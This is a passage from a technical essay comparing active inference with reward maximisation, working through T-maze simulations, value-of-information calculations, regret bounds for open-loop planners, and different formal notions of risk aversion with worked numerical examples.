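Simulated agents have a finite β, so they still give up some reward for less predictable results and, in a POMDP, for information.

The standard scheme has a further problem at finite β, because it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that share a first action. Suppose that action c has ten possible continuations, one earning 1 and nine earning nothing, and that action d has ten continuations, each earning 0.9. Every result is certain, so entropy plays no part. The agent should choose c, but at β = 10 the scheme gives d a probability of 79%, because d's ten sequences together are more probable than c's ten, only one of which earns anything. Action c becomes the more probable choice only when β is above about 23. Under the recursive scheme, the agent chooses c at β = 10, because that scheme evaluates each first action by how the agent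 would actually continue.

The theorems also assume that the agent's model is correct. An agent that must learn its model usually does so by counting its experiences. In a POMDP, it must divide each count among the hidden states according to its belief about which state it was in. Da Costa and colleagues warn that an agent with inaccurate beliefs assigns counts to the wrong states and can learn the wrong model. Minimising G then gives the best plan under that model, which may not maximise reward in the real environment.

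Even an accurate estimate may not be enough. In the two-step example, the agent might know that x and y require different second actions, but not which action suits which state. If it plans with its average estimate, it values a at 0.5, so in every round it takes b and learns nothing. In the zero-temperature limit, minimising G does not fix this, because the value of information has become too small to outweigh any difference in reward.

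The remedy is to treat the unknown rule as a hidden state and plan over future beliefs about it. Trying action a once would reveal the rule. Over two rounds, trying a first earns 0.5 and then 1, a total of 1.5, while taking b twice earns 1.2. The agent therefore explores because it expects to earn more later. Reinforcement learning researchers call this Bayes-adaptive planning, and Friston and colleagues state that sophisticated inference reduces to it in the zero-temperature limit.

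Friston and colleagues also had their rat learn where the shocks were, using a finite β and a novelty bonus. It knew what each move did and planned four moves ahead. After four visits of eight moves each, it had learned enough to plan the shortest safe path to the centre, and it had explored only the part of the maze it needed.

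## Does an agent need a separate value for information?

Expected free energy (G) includes a term for what an agent expects to learn, and an ordinary reward function does not. An agent that maximises reward can still seek information because it leads to reward later, but whether it does so depends on how it plans. Some advocates of active inference conclude from the missing term that reward maximisers lack curiosity. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* presents information gain as an intrinsic objective of active inference, and Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, report that agents maximising expected utility fail to look for informative cues.

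### The T-maze

The usual test is a T-shaped maze. A mouse starts at the centre, and the left and right arms are equally likely to contain cheese, but only one does. The arm with the cheese is worth +1 and the other arm −1. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave either of these arms once it has entered. It can also visit a lower arm, where a cue shows which side the cheese is on.

A mouse that goes straight to an arm earns 0 on average, while one that first visits the cue and then enters the arm it indicates always earns 1. The cue removes all of the mouse's uncertainty about where the cheese is, which is log 2, or 0.693 nats.

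Sajid and colleagues ran three agents through 50 trials of a similar maze. One minimised G, one maximised expected information gain and one maximised expected utility. The log preferences were 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for missing it and 0 for anything else. What the mouse found in an arm matched the cheese's location 98% of the time. The agents could not learn from one trial to the next.

The active inference agent visited the cue and then went to the cheese in every trial. The information seeker went to the cue and then stayed there or returned to the centre, since it had nothing more to learn. The expected utility agent was equally likely to start by visiting the cue or staying at the centre. In the first trial it stayed at the centre and then entered the wrong arm. When it happened to visit the cue, it went on to the cheese, so it could use information even though it did not seek it.

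Kuhn objects that an expected utility agent should visit the cue. The agent faces two lotteries. One pays +1 or −1 with even odds, so its expected utility is 0. The other goes by way of the cue and pays 1 for certain, so its expected utility is 1.

Both calculations are correct, but they describe different planners. Kuhn's agent can choose the rule "visit the cue, then enter the arm it indicates". The simulated agents could choose only among ten fixed action sequences, such as "cue, then left", and none of these lets the second move depend on the cue. "Cue, then left" finds the cheese half the time, so it is worth no more than a blind guess. This table scores all ten sequences with the standard formulas:

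| Action sequence | Expected utility | Epistemic value (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue, then stay there | 0 | 1.386 |
| Cue, then left or right | 0 | 1.288 |
| Straight to the left or right arm | 0 | 1.190 |
| Cue, then centre, or the reverse | 0 | 0.693 |
| Centre, then left or right | 0 | 0.595 |
| Centre throughout | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility agent is indifferent among all ten options. Four of them begin with the cue and four with the centre, so it starts with each equally often.

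The active inference agent is also an open-loop planner, and it does not foresee that the cue will lead it to the cheese. It visits the cue for the information alone, then replans and finds one arm much more attractive. The scoring is also rough. If the mouse stays at the cue, the formula counts the same information twice, because it scores each step as if the mouse had learned nothing from earlier steps. Going straight to an arm scores almost as well as visiting the cue first, because the arm also reveals where the cheese is, although by then the mouse can't switch arms. A softmax over the ten sequences gives the cue a 50% probability as the first move, partly because four sequences begin with it and only one begins with each arm.

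The experiment therefore fairly tests what the epistemic term adds to an open-loop planner, but it does not test expected utility theory, which does not restrict an agent to open-loop plans.

Kuhn also discusses a T-maze in which the mouse can leave an arm and collects a reward after each move. Going straight to an arm earns 2 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, because the mouse can correct its mistake. Visiting the cue first earns 1 for certain. A mouse with linear utility is indifferent, and Kuhn points out that one with concave utility prefers the cue. If utility is the square root of total reward, the expected utility is 1 for visiting the cue first and 0.71 for guessing. In this maze the mouse can learn just as much by trying an arm as by visiting the cue, so the mouse with linear utility can value information and still be indifferent.

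### What information is worth

Decision theorists measure the value of information by the reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in a 1961 book, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper. The value is the expected reward of the best choice with the information minus the expected reward of the best choice without it. In the original T-maze this is 1 − 0 = 1, so a reward maximiser would give up any amount of reward below 1 to see the cue. The same calculation works for imperfect information, so a cue that is right 80% of the time would be worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

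This value is measured in units of reward and depends on the decisions ahead. Suppose the pump operator puts the chance of a fault at 0.8 and can open the casing to find out for certain, which would give her 0.500 nats of information. On her last day the inspection is worth nothing, because running the pump is the better choice whether it is sound or faulty. With two days left, her best plan without an inspection is to repair the pump today and run it tomorrow, which earns 10. If she inspects the pump first, she can repair it only if it is faulty and run it on both days if it is sound. This earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 on average, so the same 0.500 nats are worth 2.

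Free information never has negative value to an agent that reasons correctly, because the agent could ignore it. It has positive value only if some observation would change what the agent does.

A Bayes-optimal agent in a POMDP takes all this into account without a separate term for information. Its Bellman equation is

V(b) = max over a of [expected reward of a + γ × Σ P(o | b, a) V(b′)]

Here b is the agent's current belief, b′ is the belief it would hold after taking action a and observing o, and γ is the discount factor. Because the equation evaluates V at the updated belief, it includes what the agent would gain by responding to the observation. In the T-maze, let b be the probability that the cheese is on the left. The last move is worth |2b − 1|, which is 0 at even odds and 1 when the mouse is certain. The cue moves b from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, so the mouse expects the last move to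 be worth 1 instead of 0.

An agent that maximises reward will seek information as long as it plans in a closed loop and looks far enough ahead. But finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually intractable, so a simpler planner might still benefit from a separate value for information.

### Information gain as a correction for open-loop planning

Wei analyses this possibility by treating each kind of agent as if it were solving an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agents can differ in what they count as reward and in how they expect their beliefs to change. A closed-loop planner expects to end up with one of several updated beliefs, depending on what it observes, while an open-loop planner expects a single predicted belief that averages over all the observations.

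| Agent | Counts as reward | Planning | Reason to visit the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop reward maximiser | Reward | Open-loop | None |
| Standard active inference | Reward and information | Open-loop | The information itself |
| Sophisticated inference | Reward and information | Closed-loop | The information and the later reward |
| Bayes-optimal agent | Reward | Closed-loop | The later reward |

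Wei mainly asks whether standard active inference comes closer to the Bayes-optimal agent than the open-loop reward maximiser does. All the agents update their beliefs as they act, but the open-loop agents don't account for future updates when they plan, so the reward maximiser undervalues informative actions.

Wei shows that the size of this mistake is limited by how much there is to learn. For a single decision, the value of an observation is at most

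R_max × √(2 × information gain)

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute terms. The cue in the T-maze has a value of 1, and the formula gives a limit of 1.18. An observation that carries little information therefore cannot be worth much, which makes information gain a plausible stand-in for the missing value. But the limit works in only one direction. The pump inspection on the last day carried plenty of information and was worth nothing.

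The main theorem concerns regret, the total discounted reward an agent loses compared with the Bayes-optimal policy. Let I be the average information gain per step under that policy. Then

Regret of the open-loop reward maximiser ≤ A + (C + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)²

Regret of the active inference agent ≤ A + (C + 1) γ R_max I / (1 − γ)² − (C + 1) I / (1 − γ)

A measures how much worse the agent thinks the Bayes-optimal policy's actions are than its own. C limits how much more often the agent encounters any combination of belief and action than the Bayes-optimal policy does. The large shared term is the possible loss from ignoring future observations. The last term appears only for active inference, where the value placed on information offsets part of that loss.

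The correction depends on how G is defined. The standard formula multiplies together separate predictions for each time step. In an appendix, Wei finds that using a joint prediction for the whole trajectory produces QMDP, an approximation that plans as though the agent will see the hidden state after its next move. A mouse that planned this way would expect any move to reveal where the cheese was, so it would have no reason to visit the cue.

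### What the bound establishes

The theorem's most restrictive assumption is that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, under both the agent's own policy and the Bayes-optimal one. Wei's proof needs this because it takes the difference between the information gain and √(2 × information gain), and the square root is no larger than the gain only when the gain is at least 2 nats. An observation can't provide more information than the log of the number of hidden states, so there must be at least eight states. The world must also keep producing new uncertainty, or the agent would soon run out of things to learn. The T-maze meets neither condition, because its cue provides 0.693 nats once and nothing after that.

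Wei calls the assumptions conservative and suggests that the agents would differ very little in easier problems, where partial observability soon stops mattering. The T-maze is a counterexample, because one move can remove all the uncertainty, yet the best policy earns 1 and guessing earns 0.

Another assumption is that the active inference agent's A is no larger than the reward maximiser's. Wei considers this reasonable because a bonus for information should make the agent behave more like the Bayes-optimal one, but that is close to what the theorem is meant to show. The preferences must also be strong enough that, on average, an observation increases expected reward by more than it reduces the information left to gain. One step of the proof is guaranteed only if γR_max/(1 − γ) is at least 2, although most problems with a long horizon satisfy this.

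Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds are very loose. Suppose the rewards lie between −3 and 0, as log preferences might, with γ = 0.9, I = 2 and C = 1, the lowest value C can take. Without A, the bound is 1,080 for the reward maximiser and 1,040 for the active inference agent. But no agent could lose more than 30, because the worst total is −30 and the best is 0.

A lower upper bound on regret also doesn't prove that a policy is better. If one agent's regret is at most 10 and another's is at most 8, the first agent's actual regret might be 1 and the second's 7. Wei's analysis is most useful for explaining how an epistemic term can compensate for open-loop planning. The T-maze simulation shows this in one case, which the theorem does not cover.

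### When information becomes a distraction

Sophisticated inference already allows for later observations, so it doesn't need an information bonus to correct for ignoring them. Wei notes that its planning would match the Bayes-optimal agent's exactly if it did not also add information gain to the reward. As with the two gauges, the agent maximises expected reward plus 1/β times the information gain, where β is the inverse temperature. Information therefore counts for more relative to reward when preferences are weak.

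Suppose the mouse has seen the cue and has one move left. It can take the cheese, worth 1, or turn over the top card of a shuffled deck. If its model includes the card as a hidden state, turning it over provides log 52 = 3.95 nats of information, so the mouse takes the cheese only if β is above 3.95. The card would be worth nothing to a Bayes-optimal agent. In the simulated maze, a mouse that had seen the cue would value the cheese at 5.76 nats, so it would choose the cheese over one card. Two cards would provide 7.88 nats, so it would turn them over instead of taking the cheese.

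An agent that values information separately can expect a higher total score when it knows less. A mouse that already knows what the card shows gains no information by turning it over, so it may expect a lower total score than a mouse that doesn't know. If an agent values only reward, better information never lowers the expected value of its best plan.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, argue that active inference removes the need to choose a weight for information. For POMDPs in which the agent can gather observations without changing the hidden state, they prove that minimising a recursive form of G is the same as maximising reward plus information gain, each with a weight of 1. They say this weight follows from the theory because both terms are in nats.

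But their agent uses the raw rewards of each task, so the unit of reward still affects its choices, as it did for the pump operator. In the Tiger problem, one of their tasks, a tiger is behind one of two doors and the agent must open the other. The reward is 10 for opening the right door, −100 for opening the wrong one and −1 for listening, which gives the correct answer 85% of the time. The first listen provides 0.27 nats of information. If the same rewards were recorded in units of 100, the reward for listening would be −0.01, but the first listen would still provide 0.27 nats, so the agent would have much more reason to keep listening.

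Their experiments are more informative about when an extra value for information helps a closed-loop planner. Both agents in each comparison searched the same number of steps ahead, and only one received credit for information:

| Task | Mean reward without credit for information | Mean reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger, one way to gather information | 5.15 | 5.23 |
| Diagnosis, four conditions and two tests | −2.37 | −1.50 |
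| RockSample, eight rocks of unknown quality on a grid | 11.75 | 19.57 |
| Inspection of eight components for faults | −17.85 | −20.60 |

The difference on Tiger is within the margin of error. The gains on diagnosis and RockSample must come from the limited search, since no policy can get more reward on average than a reward maximiser that searches to the end of the problem. When a useful observation leads to reward beyond the planner's horizon, a bonus for information can substitute for the reward that the search doesn't reach.

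On the inspection task, Cooper and Velasquez emphasise that the agent with the extra credit diagnosed 87.9% of the components correctly, compared with 73.0% for the other agent. They describe this as the best trade-off between reward and accuracy. However, the reward already included a penalty of 50 for each missed fault and 5 for each false alarm. Measured by that reward, the additional testing lost more than the improved accuracy gained. They also report too much exploration in a simple two-state task where mistakes carry only a mild penalty.

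In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) treat the weight on information gain as something to set for each problem. Their agent chooses experiments on an unknown system, one at a time, to maximise the weight times the information gain, minus an expected penalty for poor outcomes. They prove that the agent's beliefs converge on the truth if the experiments can distinguish between the hypotheses and the weight is high enough at every step. The minimum weight is the lowest ratio of expected penalty to information gain among the experiments. If the experiment with the lowest ratio has an expected penalty of 2 and an information gain of 0.5 nats, the weight must be at least 4.

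Too high a weight also weakens the guarantees. Li and colleagues' upper bound on total regret contains a term proportional to the largest weight used, and the number of experiments that guarantees a given accuracy rises in the same proportion. These are sufficient conditions, so an agent with a weight below the minimum might still learn. The minimum also changes as the agent learns, since later experiments usually provide less information. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) therefore proposes a weight that rises when useful information is scarce and falls as the agent approaches the knowledge it needs.

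In some models the epistemic term does not affect the agent's choice, whatever its weight. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) examines systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, which are common in control engineering. If a robot's uncertainty about its position has a variance of 4 and its sensor noise has a variance of 1 everywhere, a reading provides 0.80 nats of information in any location, so the epistemic term is the same for every plan. If the noise variance is instead 4 in the dark and 1 near a lamp, a reading provides 0.80 nats near the lamp but only 0.35 in the dark, which gives the robot a reason to move towards the lamp.

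Sometimes knowledge is the goal, as when a robot has to map a building. Researchers then use POMDPs whose rewards depend on the agent's belief. Here a separate value for information is part of what the designer wants.

### Other ways to explore

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed many exploration methods for agents that cannot compute a Bayes-optimal policy. The simplest is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Another is to add a bonus to the reward, for example when the agent reaches an unfamiliar state or makes a prediction error. A bonus for prediction errors can attract an agent to a screen of random noise, which it will never learn to predict. Epistemic value avoids this problem because pure noise reveals nothing about a hidden state.

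Some bonuses reward information gain directly. Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), for example, rewards an agent for learning how its environment responds to actions. Sajid and colleagues say such variational methods are perhaps the closest to active inference, but point out that VIME assumes the agent can see the state, so it would not reward a mouse for learning where the cheese was.

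Thompson sampling needs no bonus. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its belief and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. This works well when the agent learns from the results of the actions it is choosing between. It fails in the T-maze because the mouse would draw "left" or "right" and go straight to that arm. It would skip the cue because it would be acting as though it already knew where the cheese was.

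Information-directed sampling weighs an action's immediate expected regret against what the agent would learn from it. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the action with the lowest ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. Suppose one action has an expected regret of 0.2 and provides 0.1 nats of information, while another has an expected regret of 0.5 and provides 1 nat. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.25, so the agent takes the second action. Multiplying all the rewards by 10 changes the ratios to 40 and 25, but not the choice. An agent that minimises G would take the second action only if β were below 3, and multiplying the rewards by 10 would lower that threshold to 0.3.

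Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy developed information-directed sampling, which gives credit only for information about which action is best. The mouse would get no credit for turning over a card. But the method still looks only one step ahead, so in its basic form it does not plan a sequence of observations.

A Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning agent plans over its future beliefs about an unknown environment. It values information exactly as a Bayes-optimal agent does in any other POMDP, and its policy is just as hard to compute. One practical approximation, variBAD, trains a neural network across many related tasks to infer the current task and act accordingly.

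The simulated T-maze shows what such an agent could gain by learning across trials. Sajid and colleagues scored each trial externally, giving 5 points for finding the cheese after visiting the cue, 10 for going straight to it and −10 for choosing the wrong arm. The cheese was on the left in 46 of the 50 trials. An agent that visited the cue every time could score at most 250. One that visited it in the first five trials and went straight to the left arm after that would have scored 395. To maximise the expected score within a trial, an agent should skip the cue once it is more than 75% sure where the cheese is. The active inference agent kept visiting the cue because the researchers had not let it learn that the cheese tends to stay in the same place.

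## What does risk mean in each framework?

In the T-maze that lets the mouse leave an arm, visiting the cue first earns 1 for certain, while guessing earns 2 or 0. Da Costa and colleagues argue that an active inference agent visits the cue partly because it is risk-averse. Whether that is right depends on what "risk" means. Economists infer an agent's attitude to risk from the shape of its utility function. Control engineers adjust that attitude with the exponential criterion, which changes how the agent averages over trajectories. In active inference, the risk term is the KL divergence from predicted to preferred outcomes, and an agent that minimises it may seek out gambles.

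A simple choice is enough to distinguish these meanings of risk. An agent can take a sure reward of 0 or toss a fair coin for a reward of +1 or −1. The average reward is 0 for both options.

### Curved utility

In expected utility theory, a person is risk-averse when her utility function is concave, so each extra pound adds less utility than the last. Suppose she has 2 pounds, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she is offered a fair coin toss to win or lose 1 pound. Her utility is 1.414 if she refuses and 1.366 on average if she accepts. A sure 1.87 pounds would also give her 1.366, so she would pay up to 13 pence to avoid the toss.

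Kuhn recounts the problem that led Daniel Bernoulli to this idea. A pot starts at 2 dollars and doubles each time a coin lands heads, and the gambler collects it at the first tails. The average payout is infinite, but nobody would pay a fortune to play. With logarithmic utility, the game's expected utility is 2 log 2, or about 1.386, the same as that of a sure 4 dollars.

### The exponential criterion

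For small θ, the criterion (1/θ) log E[exp(θ × reward)] depends almost entirely on the mean and variance of the reward. The exponential is approximately 1 + θ × reward + θ² × reward²/2. Averaging this and taking the logarithm, with log(1 + y) ≈ y − y²/2, leaves θ × mean + (θ²/2) × variance. Dividing by θ gives

mean + (θ/2) × variance

A negative θ therefore penalises variance and a positive θ rewards it. The coin has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so at θ = −0.1 the approximation gives −0.05, which is almost exact. At θ = −1 it gives −0.5, while the true value is −0.434. Both values are below 0, so an agent with θ = −1 takes the sure 0 over the coin.

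Van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, prove that the criterion always moves in one direction as θ increases, unless the result is certain. They define it for costs, which reverses the sign of θ. In terms of rewards, the coin's value rises from −1 (its worst result) when θ is very negative to +1 (its best) when θ is very large.

The criterion can change what the pump operator does. Suppose she has two days left and puts the chance of a fault at 0.5. Repairing the pump today and running it tomorrow earns 10 for certain. Running it on both days earns 20 if the pump is sound and 4 if it is faulty, or 12 on average. When θ is zero, she runs it on both days, but when θ is below about −0.065, she repairs it.

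The exponential criterion is a case of curved utility. For a negative θ, maximising it is the same as maximising the expected utility of total reward with the utility function −exp(θ × reward), which is concave. The logarithm and the division by θ only convert the result back into units of reward. An agent that uses the criterion therefore satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over total reward. Unlike an agent with square-root utility, it never changes its choices when a fixed amount is added to every reward, so it is equally cautious whether it is rich or poor. The size of the stakes does matter. Doubling the coin's payoffs to +2 or −2 lowers its value at θ = −1 from −0.434 to −1.325, about three times as far below zero.

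### Caution as pessimism

The criterion can also be written as a worst case. Let P be the agent's model of what will happen and Q any alternative. For a negative θ, the criterion equals

min over Q of { E_Q[reward] + (1/|θ|) D_KL[Q ‖ P] }

Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, state the general result behind this. Let Q* be proportional to P × exp(θ × reward), which makes bad results more likely than P does. Writing out the KL divergence from Q to Q* and rearranging gives

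|θ| E_Q[reward] + D_KL[Q ‖ P] = D_KL[Q ‖ Q*] − log E_P[exp(θ × reward)]

The last term does not depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is smallest when Q equals Q*. Dividing that minimum by |θ| gives the exponential criterion.

At θ = −1, Q* gives the coin an 88.1% chance of losing. The expected reward under Q* is −0.762 and the KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.328, which add up to −0.434. The agent acts as though an opponent could bias the coin but was penalised one unit of reward for each nat of KL divergence. When θ is positive, the minimum becomes a maximum and the opponent becomes a helper, so at θ = 1 the agent acts as though it has an 88.1% chance of winning. This over-optimism is an unintentional side effect of some methods that treat control as inference.

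Economists also use an opponent to model caution. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) study a decision maker who has a model but fears that it is slightly wrong. They limit how wrong the model can be, as measured by KL divergence, and find cautious decisions by solving two-player games in which the second player chooses the error. They relate these games to Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's (1989) theory of max-min expected utility, in which a person judges each option by its lowest expected utility over a set of possible probabilities.

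The opponent can face either a penalty for distorting the model or a fixed limit on the distortion. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the agent values the coin at −0.434. With a limit of 0.328 nats, the opponent chooses the same biased coin, but the agent counts only the expected reward, so it values the coin at −0.762. Both agents refuse the coin when the alternative is a sure 0. If the alternative is a sure loss of 0.5, the first agent tosses the coin and the second accepts the loss.

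Because of this equivalence, a refusal to toss the coin does not show whether someone dislikes variable rewards or distrusts the coin. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification*, which brings robust control into statistical decision theory, separates these concerns. It uses "ambiguity" for doubt about how much weight to give each of several models, and "misspecification" for the fear that the models themselves are wrong. The ambiguity term in expected free energy (G) is unrelated and concerns noisy observations.

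### Steering through noise

Jacobson's 1973 result applies the exponential criterion to systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, where the best control has an exact formula. Suppose a vehicle is one metre from its target with one second left, and gusts of wind add a variance of one square metre per second to its position. The cost is half the squared distance at the end, plus half the squared speed of steering for each second. According to the closed form that van den Broek and colleagues give, the controller should steer towards the target at a speed of

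distance / (2 + θ)

A risk-neutral controller steers at 0.5 metres per second, compared with 1 at θ = −1 and 0.33 at θ = 1. Without wind, it would steer at 0.5 for every θ. In ordinary linear-quadratic control, the strength of the wind does not affect how one should steer, but a risk-averse controller steers harder in stronger wind.

As θ approaches −2, the speed increases without limit. At −2, every plan has an infinitely bad score, because the exponential of the squared error grows at least as fast as the probability of large errors shrinks. Peter Whittle, who called this "neurotic breakdown", extended the theory in 1981 to controllers that have only noisy measurements. In his version, the position on which a controller bases its actions depends on the costs as well as the measurements, so a risk-averse controller acts as though things were worse than the evidence alone suggests.

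Outside the linear-quadratic case, one normally has to solve a nonlinear partial differential equation to find the best control. Van den Broek and colleagues avoid this for systems in which noise and control act through the same channels and control is cheapest where the noise is strongest. Their method averages over random trajectories of the system with no control at all, giving each one a weight of

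exp(−(1/λ + θ) × cost)

where λ is the noise variance multiplied by the price of control. (Theirs is again the opposite sign for θ.) Risk sensitivity only changes the number that multiplies the cost.

They apply this to targets, which lower the final cost, and threats, which raise it. Suppose a target that lowers the final cost by 3 and a threat that raises it by 3 are equally far from the controller, on opposite sides, and λ is 1. By their formula, the target influences a risk-neutral controller's steering about 20 times as much as the threat does. At θ = −1 the two have equal influence, and at θ = −2 the threat has about 20 times as much as the target.

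However, more risk aversion does not always mean more effort. If the costs are bounded, an extremely risk-averse controller does not steer at all, because it assumes that the noise will produce the worst result whatever it does. An extremely risk-seeking controller does not steer either, because it assumes that the noise will produce the best result without any steering.

### The coin toss in active inference

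If an active inference agent faces the coin with a preference distribution proportional to exp(reward) over the three outcomes, that distribution assigns probability 0.665 to +1, 0.245 to 0 and 0.090 to −1. The agent's choice depends on how the modeller describes the coin.

If the outcomes are states that the agent can see, there is no ambiguity and G is just the risk term. G is −log 0.245 = 1.408 for the sure 0 and 0.5 log(0.5/0.665) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.090) = 0.714 for the coin. The coin has the lower G, so the agent gambles.

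Alternatively, the only hidden state may be which option the agent has taken, and the coin's result is then observation noise. If the agent's preferences are over observations, the coin's risk term is still 0.714, but ambiguity adds 0.693. The total of 1.408 equals the total for the sure 0, so the agent is indifferent between them.

In the final case, the coin is still noise, but the agent has preferences over the states and likes "took the sure 0" and "took the coin" equally. The risk term is then 0.693 for both options, and the coin's ambiguity adds another 0.693, so the agent avoids the coin.

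| Description of the coin | G of the sure 0 | G of the coin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result is an observed state | 1.408 | 0.714 | Coin |
| Result is noise, preferences over observations | 1.408 | 1.408 | Indifferent |
| Result is noise, preferences over states | 0.693 | 1.386 | Sure 0 |

The agent in the last row avoids the coin because its result is unpredictable, not to protect itself from a loss. It would do so even if the coin paid either +1 or +2. Champion and colleagues showed that an observation model restricts which preferences over observations an agent can have. Here, the coin produces +1 and −1 equally often, so any preference over the two states implies that the agent likes +1 and −1 equally.

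The agent in the first row is not risk-seeking in the economist's sense either. With preferences proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is the inverse temperature, the G of an observed outcome is −β × mean reward − entropy, plus a constant. A coin that pays +100 or −100 has the same mean and entropy as one that pays +1 or −1, so the agent is indifferent between them. Under the exponential criterion at θ = −1, the larger coin is worth −99.3. The KL divergence depends on how uncertain the outcome is, whereas the economist's and the engineer's measures depend on how far apart the payoffs are.

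A modeller can still make the first agent cautious by putting a curved utility into its preferences. If β is 1 and winning has a utility of 1, the agent refuses the coin only when losing has a utility below −2.39, because the expected utility must be low enough to cancel the 0.693 that the coin gains from its entropy. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would refuse when losing had a utility below −1.

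### When the preference distribution is a bell curve

Many models of the body and of robots use Gaussian preferences. If the agent predicts a mean m and standard deviation s, and prefers a mean m* and standard deviation σ, the KL divergence is

log(σ/s) + (s² + (m − m*)²) / (2σ²) − 1/2

For any m, this is lowest when s equals σ. Take again the animal that prefers a body temperature of 37 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and suppose that all its options give the right average:

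| Predicted standard deviation | KL divergence | Expected quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 degrees | 0.318 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 degree | 0.807 | 2 |

An animal that minimised the quadratic cost, which is the fall in log probability from its peak, would keep its temperature as steady as possible. If it minimised the KL divergence instead, it would bring the standard deviation of its temperature towards half a degree, even if that made its temperature more variable. The KL divergence would be infinite if the temperature never varied.

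This conclusion also depends on where the variation comes from. If the animal's state is certain and all the variation is noise in its observations, the ambiguity term cancels the entropy term and leaves only the quadratic cost. The animal then always prefers less variation because its utility, the logarithm of a bell curve, is concave, as in ordinary risk aversion.

### Conflicting claims about risk aversion

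Gershman writes that active inference becomes a form of risk-sensitive control when observations are random rewards, because it favours actions that reduce the variability of outcomes. In the formula behind this claim, the expected free energy G is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain. With exact inference, this difference equals ambiguity. The formula contains no separate preference distribution, because it uses the probability of each observation under the plan itself.

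The claim is therefore correct about ambiguity, and it matches the behaviour of the agent that avoided the coin when its result was noise. For an observed coin, the entropy and the information gain are both 0.693, so they cancel in Gershman's formula and the agent is indifferent. If a preference distribution replaces the plan's own probabilities, the agent gambles. Even where the claim holds, entropy, unlike variance, doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so the agent would avoid a coin flip for pennies as strongly as one for thousands of pounds.

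In an appendix to *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues classify expected free energy as risk-averse and expected reward, with or without a bonus for information gain, as not risk-averse. They reason that an agent that minimises the KL divergence from predictions to preferences avoids outcomes to which its preferences assign very low probability.

An active inference agent avoids plans that risk catastrophe, but an expected utility maximiser with the same log preferences avoids them more strongly. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of a catastrophe whose log preference is 20 nats below that of a safe outcome, and otherwise leads to the safe outcome. Its expected utility is 2 nats lower than that of certain safety. Its KL divergence is only 1.675 nats higher, because the entropy of its outcomes, 0.325 nats, is subtracted.

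Da Costa and colleagues illustrate their claim with the T-maze in which the agent can leave the arms, and each step in an arm puts 1,000 dollars at stake. They say the active inference agent goes to the cue because it is safe and informative, whereas an agent that maximises reward plus information gain is indifferent between the cue and the arms. They explain the active inference agent's choice in words, but their formula does not support that choice if the agent's preferences are proportional to exp(reward).

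In this maze, a state combines the agent's location with which arm holds the reward. Wherever the agent goes first, either arm is equally likely to hold the reward, so the predicted states have an entropy of 0.693. The average reward is 0 both at the cue and in an arm. Ambiguity is zero everywhere, because the state determines what the agent sees. Going to the cue, going to an arm and staying in the centre therefore all have the same G. Recursive planning rules out the centre, since the agent would learn nothing there, but the cue and the arms remain tied.

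They note that a reward maximiser would also choose the cue if the loss counted as −1,001, but object that nobody can say whether −1,001 or −1,005 is right. However, the same small change would break the tie for the active inference agent. In either framework, someone has to decide how bad a loss is compared with a gain, and an active inference modeller does this when specifying the preference distribution.

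Kuhn replies with an example in which an active inference agent is indifferent between two options. A paraglider can try to climb a 1-kilometre mountain, with a 60% chance of success, or a 1.5-kilometre mountain, with a 40% chance. The reward is the height in kilometres if she succeeds and zero if she fails, so the expected reward is 0.6 for both. Leaving out the constant, G is also the same for both, at −0.6 − 0.673 = −1.273. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the square root of height would choose the lower mountain, because its expected utility is 0.60 and the higher one's is 0.49. If her utility were the square of height, she would choose the higher mountain.

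The tie comes from Kuhn's choice of numbers, since chances of 60% and 40% have the same entropy as chances of 40% and 60%. Adding a third mountain, 1.2 kilometres high with a 50% chance of success, shows more clearly how active inference differs:

| Height | Chance of success | Variance of reward | G | Exponential criterion at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 60% | 0.24 | −1.273 | 0.477 |
| 1.2 km | 50% | 0.36 | −1.293 | 0.430 |
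| 1.5 km | 40% | 0.54 | −1.273 | 0.372 |

The active inference agent chooses the middle mountain and is indifferent between the other two. A risk-averse agent would rank the mountains from lowest to highest and a risk-seeking agent would do the reverse, so this ranking fits neither. Kuhn grants that active inference could reproduce a cautious paraglider's choice by putting her own utility function into the preference distribution, but he doubts that this fits the theory's aim of describing agents in purely physical terms.

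### Another divergence

If KL divergence does not measure risk aversion, a different divergence might. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α[P ‖ C] = (1/(α − 1)) log E_P[(P/C)^(α − 1)]

It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1. A higher α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under the agent's predictions P than under the target C.

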